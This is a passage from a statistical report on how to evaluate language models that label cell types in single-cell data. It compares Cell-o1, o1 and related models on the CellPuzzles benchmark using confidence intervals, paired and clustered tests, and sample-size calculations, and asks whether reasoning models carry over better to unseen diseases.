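| Lupus | 100 | 38 | 37 | +1.0 |
| Colorectal cancer | 251 | 76 | 78 | −0.8 |
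| All four | 539 | 190 | 163 | +5.0 |

Cell-o1 leads o1 by 10.8 points (39.0% to 28.2%) if every disease counts equally, but by only 5.0 points if every batch does. Cell-o1 solved 27 more batches than o1, and melanoma accounts for 26 of that difference. On the other three diseases together, Cell-o1 solved 156 of 476 batches and o1 solved 155.

So the original results depend on melanoma even more than the later results from Yu and colleagues do. In melanoma, o1 probably kept swapping the same two labels.

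### How wide the intervals are

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval suits a proportion such as 34 out of 63. With p as the observed proportion, n as the number of batches and z = 1.96, it is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

On melanoma, this gives an interval of 42% to 66% for Cell-o1 and 7% to 23% for o1. The direct-answer Llama model solved 21 of the 63 batches, which gives an interval of 23% to 46%. On the other three diseases combined, the interval is 29% to 37% for both Cell-o1 and o1.

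The intervals for Cell-o1 and the Llama model overlap slightly, but the models can still differ, so the comparison needs an interval for the difference between them. The standard error of that difference (the typical size of its chance error) is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors. Here the difference is 21 points, with an interval from 4 to 38. If the 63 batches are independent, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

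The textbook alternative to the Wilson interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. They simulated tests with a known true accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones performed well.

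For Cell-o1 on melanoma, the choice of formula makes almost no difference, since the textbook formula also gives 42% to 66%, but it matters near 0% and 100%. GPT-4o-mini solved none of the 63 melanoma batches, so the textbook formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval of 0% to about 6% is much more sensible.

### Comparing two models on the same batches

Cell-o1 and o1 labeled the same 539 batches, and some batches are hard for both. A paired test makes use of this by looking only at the batches where the models disagree. If b is the number that only Cell-o1 solved and c the number that only o1 solved, then

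lead = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A paired test leaves the lead unchanged, but the standard error shrinks when the models tend to succeed on the same batches. The test requires only keeping the batch-by-batch results. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired tests wherever feasible and calls the reduction in variance "free".

If we treat the two models' results as unrelated, Cell-o1's 5.0-point lead has an interval of −0.6 to 10.6 points, so it could be due to chance. A paired comparison also requires the number of batches that both models solved, which the published tables don't include. We would expect about 57 shared batches if the models' successes were unrelated, and the paired interval would exclude zero if there were 81 or more.

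Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the variance of the difference between two models on a single question is close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. That is about half of what an unpaired test assumes. By this rule of thumb, a paired test would probably narrow the interval here to roughly 1 to 9 points. Outside melanoma, the lead is one batch in 476, which is too small for pairing to make the comparison conclusive.

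The same rule casts doubt on some of the finer rankings in the later work. Yu and colleagues point out that different versions of scOPD came first on different diseases. On lupus, the best two versions solved 53 and 44 of 100 batches, and on colorectal cancer they solved 92 and 82 of 251. Both differences are within two standard errors, even without correcting for having picked the winner from four versions. On melanoma, the best two solved 44 and 30 of 63, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

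### Cells, batches, donors and studies

Every interval so far assumes that the batches are independent, but the data are nested, with cells inside batches, batches inside donors, donors inside studies, and only four diseases at the top. Observations from the same group tend to resemble each other, so each adds less evidence than an independent observation would.

At the lowest level, the cells themselves may not be independent. In Yu and colleagues' results, Cell-o1 labeled 446 of 504 melanoma cells correctly. Treating the cells as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But if every error is a swap within a pair, only the 252 pairs are independent, and the standard error rises to 2.0 points.

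Batches from one donor share a tumour or an immune system, along with the donor description in the prompt. Donors in one study share a laboratory and naming habits. If a model misinterprets one of those names, it can fail every batch in the study for the same reason, and 63 such failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 63.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. Score each batch 1 or 0, subtract the overall average, and add up the results within each donor:

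clustered standard error = √(sum over donors of (donor's total deviation)²) / n

In an invented test with four donors and five batches each, a model solves every batch from two donors and none from the other two, so its accuracy is 50%. The ordinary standard error, which treats the 20 batches as independent, is 11 points. Each donor's total deviation from the mean is +2.5 or −2.5, so the clustered standard error is √25/20, or 25 points. Four independent results would give the same standard error. This is the right figure because the other 16 batches only repeated the result of the first batch from each donor.

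The correction can be large. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that correcting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62, and on another reading test it barely changed. To compare two models, the tester applies the same formula to the difference between their scores on each batch, which accounts for both pairing and clustering.

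Resampling is an alternative that needs no formula. A program draws donors at random with replacement until it has as many as the original test, keeps all the batches of each donor it draws, and recalculates the lead. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the leads form the interval. The program must draw whole donors, because drawing single batches would treat batches from the same donor as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions in ordinary text, because several paraphrases of one question are not independent.

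Neither method works well with a handful of groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, the clustered formula produced intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had the right coverage at every size they tried, and it still can't supply information about donors who were never sampled.

### Why more batches can't describe a fifth disease

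The interval around an accuracy score depends on which population of questions the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance on AI testing from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

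CellPuzzles also has a population of diseases, which matters more. Someone who wants to use Cell-o1 on psoriasis samples cares how its lead varies between diseases. The two calculations below use the same published results and the same average lead of 10.8 points.

| What the tester treats as the sample | 95% interval for the average lead |
|---|---|
| Batches, with these four diseases fixed | 5 to 17 points |
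| Diseases, as four draws from many | −22 to +43 points |

The first interval applies to other batches from the same four diseases. With ten times as many batches, it would shrink to about a third of its width. The second interval is calculated from the four diseases' leads (+41.3, +1.6, +1.0 and −0.8), which have a standard deviation of 20 points. More batches would hardly change it, because most of the spread is between diseases.

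The second interval assumes that leads follow a bell curve, which the melanoma result makes hard to believe, so its exact limits mean little. Resampling diseases doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends mostly on how often melanoma is drawn. Melanoma is missing from 32% of samples of four diseases drawn with replacement, and the average lead in those samples is never above 1.6 points.

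Counting wins is a cruder test, and four diseases are too few for it. Suppose two models are equally good, so each is as likely as the other to come out ahead on any disease. The probability that one of them wins all four is 2/2⁴, or 12.5%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. With five diseases the probability is 6.3%, and with six it is 3.1%, so six is the smallest number of diseases on which consistent wins alone could count as significant evidence. Cell-o1 did not beat o1 consistently.

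### The same model, tested twice

A language model can give a different answer each time it labels the same batch. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Yu and colleagues' repeat test of Cell-o1 on CellPuzzles is an example.

Cell-o1 solved 32.9% of 1,095 in-domain batches (about 360) in the original paper and 27.8% (about 304) in the later test. On breast cancer, it rose from 42 of 125 batches (33.6%) to 55 (44.0%). Because one score fell and the other rose, a stricter test alone does not explain both changes.

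Random variation in the answers probably doesn't explain the in-domain change. When a model labels the same n batches twice, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is at most √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy. It reaches that maximum only if the model is equally unsure about every batch. The in-domain scores differ by 5.1 points, and the maximum standard error is 2.0 points. The generation settings, the prompt or the program that reads the answers more likely caused this difference. The breast cancer scores differ by 10.4 points, and the maximum standard error is 6.2 points, so chance could conceivably explain that difference.

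The choice of run also determines whether Cell-o1's lead over o1 is statistically significant. With the original scores from the first paper, the unpaired interval for the lead across all 539 batches includes zero. With the later scores from the second paper, the lead is 34 batches, or 6.3 percentage points, and the interval is 0.7 to 11.9.

Yu and colleagues report scores for o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o that match the original ones, so they probably didn't rerun these models. They seem to have compared a new run of Cell-o1 with old runs of the other three. Any change in the testing setup would then have affected only Cell-o1's score.

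Copying scores can also introduce mistakes. The in-domain figures for Llama 3.3 70B appear to belong to the original paper's fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They make Llama 3.3 70B, which was not fine-tuned, seem to lose much of its accuracy on the unseen diseases. Rerunning the model would have exposed the error.

A tester should therefore run every model in the comparison with the same code and settings, several times if possible, and average each batch's score over the runs. Miller calculates the benefit for a test where answers are scored right or wrong and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Miller also advises against lowering the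 model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to make scores more stable, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the remaining variance.

Some researchers instead run the whole test a few times and report the spread of the scores as their error bar. Wang objects that this measures only how much the model's answers vary between runs. A model that gave the same answers every time would have an error bar of zero, however few batches the test had. Rerunning a finished model also doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so a proper comparison of two training methods, such as those behind Cell-o1 and scOPD, requires training a model more than once with each method.

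Other choices add variation that usually goes unreported. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists the prompt, the temperature and the scoring method among the sources of error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing found that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

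### A sample-size calculation

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model's batch-level accuracy on one unseen disease is 10 points higher than an old model's, for example 40% against 30%. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Miller's formula for the number of batches comes down to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

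where d is the difference to detect (0.10) and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one batch. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

1. **Without pairing**, V is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.45, and the test needs 354 batches for each model.

2. **With pairing**, Wang's rule of thumb puts V at about 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The same test now needs 179 batches, labeled by both models.

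3. **With several batches per donor**, the number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of batches per donor and r is the correlation between score differences within a donor. If m is 5 and r is 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the test needs 322 batches, from about 65 donors.

The value of r is a guess, and a tester should estimate it from a pilot study. If r were 0, the number of donors wouldn't matter, but if it were 1, the test would need 179 donors no matter how many batches each one supplied.

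Turning the formula around gives the smallest difference that each existing test set has an 80% chance of detecting, with paired results.

| Test set | Batches | Smallest difference, independent batches | Smallest difference, with the factor of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 63 | 17 points | 23 points |
| Lupus | 100 | 13 points | 18 points |
| Breast cancer | 125 | 12 points | 16 points |
| Colorectal cancer | 251 | 8 points | 11 points |
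| All four combined | 539 | 6 points | 8 points |

Only colorectal cancer has enough data to detect a 10-point difference by itself, and only if its batches are close to independent. A null result on melanoma or lupus would be almost no evidence that two models are equally good. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many batches.

These figures are still about known diseases. To detect an average lead of 10 points across diseases in general, the tester also has to allow for how much the true lead varies between them. If s is the standard deviation of that variation and each disease supplies n batches, the variance of one disease's measured lead is

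s² + 1.8 × V / n

The next table gives the number of diseases the test needs if s is 10 points. The numbers include a small correction because the tester must estimate the variation from few diseases.

| Batches per disease | Diseases | Total batches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 850 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 250 | 12 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 |

Going from 50 batches per disease to 1,000 reduces the number of diseases needed by only six and multiplies the total number of batches by 13. Labeled cells from a disease already in the test are usually easier to get than cells from a new disease, but they improve the comparison much less. If s were 20 points, about the spread of Cell-o1's four leads over o1, a test with 100 batches per disease would need around 37 diseases.

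CellPuzzles has 31 diseases in its main collection, so holding them out in rotation could supply enough diseases for the more optimistic case. But many have too few batches to be much use alone, and most of the batches come from lung diseases. The leads would probably vary less among lung diseases than among diseases in general, which would make the test look more precise than it is.

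## Do reasoning models carry over better than models that answer directly?

Cell-o1 and o1 both write out their reasoning, so comparing them can't show whether doing so helps on a new disease. The closest published comparison is between Cell-o1 and the two direct-answer models that Fang and colleagues trained. Cell-o1 does better, but its training also differed in several other ways, any of which could explain the result.

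### The case for reasoning

Cell-o1 and one of the direct-answer models both started as Qwen2.5-7B. In-domain, the direct-answer model labeled 24.8% of batches entirely correctly and Cell-o1 labeled 32.9%. On the four unseen diseases, the direct-answer model fell to an average of 11.7%, while Cell-o1 rose to 39.0%. Cell-o1's lead grew from 8 points to 27. If the batches are independent, the interval for the larger lead is roughly 22 to 33 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. An easier test doesn't explain it either, since both models labeled the same batches and their scores moved in opposite directions.

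Fang and colleagues suggest that working step by step helps a model adapt to new contexts. A plausible reason is that a direct-answer model has to label the first cell immediately, with only a fixed amount of computation before each token. A reasoning model can first identify cell 4 as the B cell because it expresses MS4A1, remove that label from the list, and return to an ambiguous cell with fewer options left.

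Writing out reasoning steps may also lead the model to use more of what it learned before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B's general training text probably linked the gene MLANA to melanocytes, even though the fine-tuning data had no melanoma batches. Fine-tuning on labels alone rewards any pattern that predicts the label in the training studies, including technical effects that are absent from a new study.

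### What else differed between the models

| | Direct-answer Qwen | Cell-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Output | Labels | Written steps, then labels |
| Fine-tuning examples | Number not stated | 3,912 batches that o1 had solved |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 6,912 batches |
| Text written at test time | Short | Much longer |

Only the first row is the same for both models. Cell-o1 had an extra stage of training, and its fine-tuning examples excluded the batches that o1 failed. A direct-answer model doesn't need reasoning traces from o1, so it can learn from those batches too.

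The other direct-answer model, built from Llama 3.1 8B, is a reason to doubt that answering directly caused the fall. Its accuracy barely changed, from 29.7% in-domain to 28.3% on the unseen diseases. That is about the same as o1's 28.2%, even though the model is small and writes no reasoning. The two direct-answer models differ by almost 17 points on the unseen diseases, which is more than Cell-o1's lead of about 11 points over the better one.

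### Reasoning traces without reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on o1's reasoning traces and tested it before and after reinforcement learning. The direct-answer Llama from the earlier paper is a third version of the same base model. The figures are batch-level accuracy.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Tested by | In-domain | Four diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Fang and colleagues | 29.7% | 28.3% |
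| Reasoning traces only | Yu and colleagues | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| Reasoning traces, then full scOPD | Yu and colleagues | 37.4% | 36.4% |

Training a model on reasoning traces alone gave worse results than training it to answer directly, on both familiar and unseen diseases. The reasoning model did better than the direct-answer version only with the rest of scOPD, which adds reinforcement learning, token-by-token correction and eight answers per batch at test time. These are separate studies with separate code, and Cell-o1's in-domain score differed by 5 points between them. Differences in setup are less likely to explain a 17-point gap, but they could.

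The model trained only on traces labelled 62.3% of in-domain cells correctly, almost matching the direct-answer model's 64.1%. Most of its deficit was in getting whole batches right. One likely reason is that o1's traces come disproportionately from easier batches. Another is that Yu and colleagues average the fine-tuning error over every token of the response. If a trace has 600 tokens of reasoning and 40 tokens of labels, the labels make up only about 6% of what the model is trained to reproduce, whereas they make up nearly all of it for a direct-answer model.

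A low score is a different matter from poor carry-over, however. To separate them, take the reasoning model's lead over the direct-answer model on each test and see whether it grows on the unseen diseases:

extra carry-over = lead on unseen diseases − lead in-domain

Applied to the published scores, in percentage points, this report's calculation gives:

| Reasoning model | Direct-answer model | Lead in-domain | Lead on unseen diseases | Extra carry-over |
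|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-o1 | Qwen | +8.1 | +27.3 | +19.2 |
| Cell-o1 | Llama | +3.2 | +10.7 | +7.5 |
| Llama, traces only | Llama | −16.8 | −8.3 | +8.5 |
| Llama, full scOPD | Llama | +7.7 | +8.1 | +0.4 |

All four differences favour reasoning, and the last three remain positive when melanoma is excluded. This is some evidence that reasoning models carry over better. But each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 7 points from chance alone, and three of the rows depend on the same direct-answer model. The most accurate reasoning model in the table, scOPD, carried over no better than that direct-answer model.

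### What the second stage of training adds

The scOPD tests include a fairer comparison of training methods, because the base model, traces and test code stay the same. This table gives batch-level accuracy for Qwen3-8B. The disease figures are unweighted averages calculated for this report.

| Training and number of answers | In-domain | Four diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Traces only, one answer | 17.4% | 26.3% |
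| Traces only, eight answers with refinement | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| Both stages, one answer | 29.8% | 46.9% |
| Both stages, eight answers with refinement | 31.1% | 47.8% |

With one answer per batch, the second stage adds 12 points on familiar diseases and 21 on unseen ones. Melanoma again accounts for much of the difference between those gains. Without melanoma, the second stage roughly doubles the odds of a perfect batch on both familiar and unseen diseases, so its benefit seems to have carried over in full. Every model in this experiment writes out its reasoning, so it is unknown whether a model that answers directly would gain as much.

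Extra answers helped the traces-only model by 4 to 5 points and the fully trained one by about 1. Allowing one model more attempts can therefore make a comparison unfair, and how unfair depends on how well trained that model is. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, also notes that generating longer or multiple lines of reasoning can itself improve results.

Yu and colleagues also skipped the first stage and started the second from the untrained base model, still allowing eight answers. The resulting model scored 3 points lower in-domain but about 9 points lower on the three diseases other than melanoma. Imitating o1's reasoning may therefore be especially helpful on unseen diseases. The experiment can't separate the effect of the written steps from that of seeing more correct labels, which the traces also contain.

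### The comparison that would separate the causes

The comparison lacks a model that answers directly and is also trained with reinforcement learning. The method doesn't require written steps, because the model can produce eight sets of labels for a batch and the same rule can score them. The main practical difficulty is that a model fine-tuned only on labels may produce the same labels all eight times and so learn nothing. Sampling at a higher temperature would make the labels vary more.

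With that model included, there are four combinations. The scores below are invented and stand for batch-level accuracy on unseen diseases.

| | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 25% | 36% |
| Written steps | 20% | 39% |

The published comparison is between the bottom-right and top-left cells, which here would give reasoning a 14-point advantage. But reinforcement learning raises the direct-answer model's score by 11 points without any reasoning, and written steps add only 3 more. The tester would then need the same four scores in-domain. If written steps also add 3 points there, they make the model more accurate in general but don't help its accuracy carry over to new diseases.

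The four models should share everything else:

- **Base model.** The tester should repeat the experiment with at least Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, since their direct-answer versions behaved so differently.
- **Examples.** All four should learn from the same batches, including the same 3,912 in fine-tuning. A fifth model, fine-tuned to answer directly on every available training batch, would show how much the selection by o1 costs.
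- **Reinforcement learning.** Both models that receive it need the same scoring rule, the same number of attempts per batch and the same number of passes through the data.
- **Inference budget.** The tester should compare the models once with a single answer each and once with equal amounts of generated text. If a reasoned answer takes 900 tokens and a direct one takes 60, the direct-answer model gets 15 attempts, from which a program picks the one that differs least from the rest.

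When both models train on the same number of examples, the reasoning model uses more computation because it processes far more text for each batch. A tester could also match the computation by giving the direct-answer model more passes through the data, though too many passes might make it memorise the examples.

### GPT-4o, o1 and models with a switch

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to reason at length. OpenAI made both and trained only o1 this way, but they also differ in training data and methods that OpenAI has not fully published, and GPT-4o can write out steps when a prompt asks for them. Whether o1's advantage grew or shrank on the four held-out diseases also depends on the measure. Its lead in batch-level accuracy grew from 16 points in-domain to 20 on those diseases, but its odds of a perfect batch fell from 8 times GPT-4o's to 4 times.

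Some newer models let the user turn reasoning on or off. Comparing the two modes gives a cleaner test because both answers come from the same model. The test is still imperfect, as a developer may have put more effort into one mode, and the reasoning mode uses more computation. Such a model also hasn't been fine-tuned on CellPuzzles, so the test shows only whether reasoning helps more on the disease batches than on the others. To find out whether reasoning preserves what the model learned from other diseases, a tester would have to fine-tune the model in both modes.

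The epidemiology benchmark EpiQAL comes fairly close to this design. Wei and colleagues asked 15 models the same questions with and without a prompt to write out intermediate steps (chain of thought). The averages here were calculated for this report from their results for each model.

| Type of question | Entirely correct, no chain of thought | Entirely correct, chain of thought | Models that improved |
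|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 79% | 81% | 11 of 15 |
| Multi-step inference | 55% | 64% | 11 of 15 |
| Reconstructing conclusions | 52% | 54% | 10 of 15 |

Writing out the reasoning helped most on questions that needed several steps, but the gains were very uneven. On these questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 32% to 67%, while GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. On reconstructing conclusions, GPT-5-mini fell from 60% to 56%, and Wei and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning can amplify errors when the evidence is incomplete.

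Part of the gain on multi-step questions evidently came from written steps helping several models stop selecting extra options, rather than helping them find the right answer. Models were not told that each question had only one correct option, so they often chose it along with a wrong one. Average F1, which gives partial credit for such answers, rose by less than 2 points, while the share of entirely correct answers rose by 9. CellPuzzles leaves less room for this improvement because each cell gets one label.

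A CellPuzzles batch involves both recall and inference. Recognising a monocyte from CD14 and LYZ is close to recall, while matching the two remaining labels to their cells takes several steps. If the EpiQAL pattern holds, reasoning should help most on batches full of closely related cell types. But EpiQAL compares prompts, not training methods, and two of its models are built to reason whichever prompt they get. It also doesn't measure whether chain of thought helps more on unfamiliar material.

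### Newer biological benchmarks

*CELLCHAIN* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on how cells respond to altered genes, signalling proteins and drugs. It lists only two models as non-reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. Both scored 33.3%, the chance level for three options, when asked how strongly a cell depends on a gene. Two reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and Hy3, got the same score, so this result is not clear evidence that reasoning helps. The best score was 57.5%, from GPT-5.6 Sol.

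The drug task separates reasoning models from models that answer directly better. The model has to pick which of two cell lines is more sensitive to a drug, so guessing would score 50% on average. Llama 3.3 70B scored 33.3% and Llama 4 Scout 35.4%, while the 16 reasoning models ranged from 40.4% to 70.8%. Each question includes figures for both cell lines' sensitivity to other drugs, with larger numbers meaning greater sensitivity. When Xia and colleagues swapped the two cell lines' figures, both Llama models became more accurate, probably because they had been reading the scale backwards.

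GPT-OSS-20B had the highest score on this task, but it may have done very little biological reasoning. Xia and colleagues tried a simple rule that averages each cell line's past figures and picks the higher average. With every drug weighted equally, the rule and GPT-OSS-20B both scored 64.2%. With the figures exchanged, GPT-OSS-20B scored 35.8%, exactly what the rule would score. Reasoning may have helped it apply a stated rule in the right direction, which is useful but a much narrower skill than understanding how a cell responds to a drug.

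*CELLCHAIN* can't settle whether reasoning models carry over better, because the two groups also differ in other ways. The two non-reasoning models are both from Meta and are the oldest of the 18. The reasoning models could also output up to 32,768 tokens, four times the standard limit.

*scPilot* is closer to how experts annotate cells. It lets a language model inspect single-cell data, run analysis tools and revise its labels, which raised o1's average annotation accuracy by 11%. Because the method combines reasoning with repeated access to the data, the improvement is evidence for the whole procedure more than for written reasoning steps. In CellPuzzles, neither direct-answer models nor Cell-o1 can return to the gene data.

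### Does reinforcement learning carry over better in other tasks?

The best-known evidence for reinforcement learning (RL) comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They first trained an 11-billion-parameter model on example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then continued from that point with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation.

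In one task, the model combines four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as stated in the prompt. In the other, the model follows directions through a city, with compass directions in training and "left" or "right" in the test. In separate tests, Chu and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed what the model sees, switching from black cards to red or from New York to other cities.

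| What changed in the test | Starting point | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Direction words, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card colour, as images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City, as images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More fine-tuning made the model worse at every new version, while reinforcement learning made it better. A new disease is most like the cases in the last two rows, since the task stays the same and only the appearance of the input changes. The result supports the view that reinforcement learning, rather than the written steps, explains why Cell-o1 did so much better than the direct-answer Qwen.

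Three details limit how far it applies to CellPuzzles. First, the model received feedback from a checker and could revise its answer over several rounds. On the text version of the card task, reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the new rule by 6 points when the model had ten rounds, but by only 0.5 points when it had one. Cell-o1's training scores one answer per attempt, without revision, so it resembles the one-round condition, which had the smallest gain.

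Second, reinforcement learning depended on how much fine-tuning came before it. Without any fine-tuning, the model wrote long, rambling responses and failed to improve. If it had been fine-tuned too much, it kept following the old rule, and reinforcement learning could not fix this. Chu and colleagues also suspect that, on the image version of the card task, fine-tuning trained the model mostly on the reasoning text and too little on the few tokens that name the cards. The same imbalance may have held back the Llama model trained only on o1's traces.

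Third, "SFT memorizes" overstates what happened in CellPuzzles. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B solved none of the 539 disease batches before fine-tuning, but the version fine-tuned to answer directly averaged 28.3% on the same diseases. Fine-tuning on labels must therefore have taught it a good deal that carried over, even if some of that was only how to format an answer.

A later study of models that handle images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), also questions whether the training method itself explains the difference. It looks for the cause in the training data and proposes filtering the examples to narrow the gap between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also notes that small models sometimes reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning.

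Cell-o1's reinforcement learning filters its training data automatically. A batch on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails has no effect on the model, so training concentrates on batches of intermediate difficulty. If Cell-o1's advantage comes from this selection, a direct-answer model fine-tuned on the same batches might carry over just as well. The tester could identify these batches by running the model eight times on each training batch and keeping those it solves between one and seven times.

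### When the steps are right and the answer is wrong

Some researchers doubt that written reasoning carries over at all. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate result before the answer.

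The models got 100% of puzzles entirely right when the combinations came from training. They were then trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. They got only 0.01% of the final answers right, even though training had included both operations and their reasoning steps were correct every time.

The opposite also happened when models trained on one order of the two operations were tested on the reverse order. They got every answer right but the reasoning wrong every time, because they kept writing the intermediate result from the order they had trained on. Their answers were still right because the order doesn't affect the result. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way, through NCCYR in one order and PPLEA in the other.

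Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can write out what looks like reasoning without basing its answer on it. It is weaker evidence about Cell-o1, which started from a model with broad knowledge of language and biology, whereas the models in this experiment were trained only on letters. However, the researchers report similar patterns after fine-tuning larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters. They also found that adding a tiny share of the new combination to the training data, about 0.015%, let a model adapt quickly.

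The paper also offers a mathematical bound on the error. In simplified form, it is

test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data

where B is the largest possible error on one example and Δ measures how different the training and test data are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The bound allows large errors on very different data, but it doesn't predict them. Nothing in it is specific to reasoning either, so it applies equally to a direct-answer model.

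The formula is uninformative for CellPuzzles. If every prompt names the patient's disease, no training prompt can match a prompt from the melanoma set, so Δ is 1. By this measure, two prompts can count as completely different even if they describe nearly identical cells. With errors scored as 0 or 1, the formula then guarantees only that the error rate is below some number greater than 200%.

The letter puzzles were not tested on models that answer directly. The results show that reasoning can fail on a new combination, but a direct-answer model might fail just as badly, so they give no reason to prefer direct answers for a new disease.

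### Is a written explanation evidence of a sound answer?

A biologist can at least read a reasoning model's explanation and look for mistakes. Fang and colleagues had experts blindly review 100 reasoning outputs, and grouped the errors into five types. Blinding is important because a reviewer who knows that the labels are right may judge the reasoning more kindly. The sample is large enough to reveal common faults, but not to measure their rates precisely. A fault found in 10 of the 100 outputs could have a true rate from about 6% to 17%.

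Classifying errors helps a developer decide what to fix. A user wants to know whether a convincing explanation makes the labels more likely to be right, which depends on how often wrong answers also come with convincing explanations. Suppose a model labels 40 of 100 batches entirely correctly, and experts find the reasoning convincing in 32 of those 40. The user also needs to know how often experts find the reasoning convincing in the other 60.

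| Wrong batches with convincing reasoning | All batches with convincing reasoning | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 60 | 44 | 73% |
| 36 of 60 | 68 | 47% |
| 48 of 60 | 80 | 40% |

In the first row, a convincing explanation is good evidence that the batch is right, raising the chance from 40% to 73%, but in the last row it is no evidence. Reviewers can tell these cases apart by recording, for every output, how good the reasoning is and whether the labels are correct.

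The training gives no particular reason to expect the first row, because neither Cell-o1's reward nor the filter on o1's traces checks the reasoning itself. Yu and colleagues write that more of their model's attempts had "both correct assignments and valid reasoning" as training went on, but their test for this also checks only the labels and the format.

A model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning, even when that reasoning is biologically accurate. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models often gave the same final answer after researchers corrupted or removed their intermediate steps. A tester could try this on CellPuzzles by changing one step in a written explanation, for example from "cell 3 expresses CD14, so it is a monocyte" to "cell 3 expresses MS4A1, so it is a B cell", and letting the model continue from there. If the model still labels cell 3 a monocyte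 without correcting the step, the original step was probably not the basis for the label. If its output notes that MS4A1 is missing from the gene list, the model is checking its reasoning against the data, which is better evidence than a fluent explanation.

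## What does a good score say about reliability in real use?

In CellPuzzles, every batch comes with a list of the correct cell types. A laboratory with new samples has to work out which types are present, groups the cells into clusters before labeling them, and has no correct labels to check its answers against. A good benchmark score is useful to that laboratory only to the extent that these differences don't affect accuracy.

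### Naming cell types without a list

Fang and colleagues repeated the in-domain test without the candidate lists, so each model had to generate a name for every cell. The table shows the percentage of cells labeled correctly.

| Model | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| o3-mini | 58.0 | 42.9 |
| Cell-o1 | 68.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.5 | 33.3 |
| Direct-answer Qwen | 61.8 | 24.9 |
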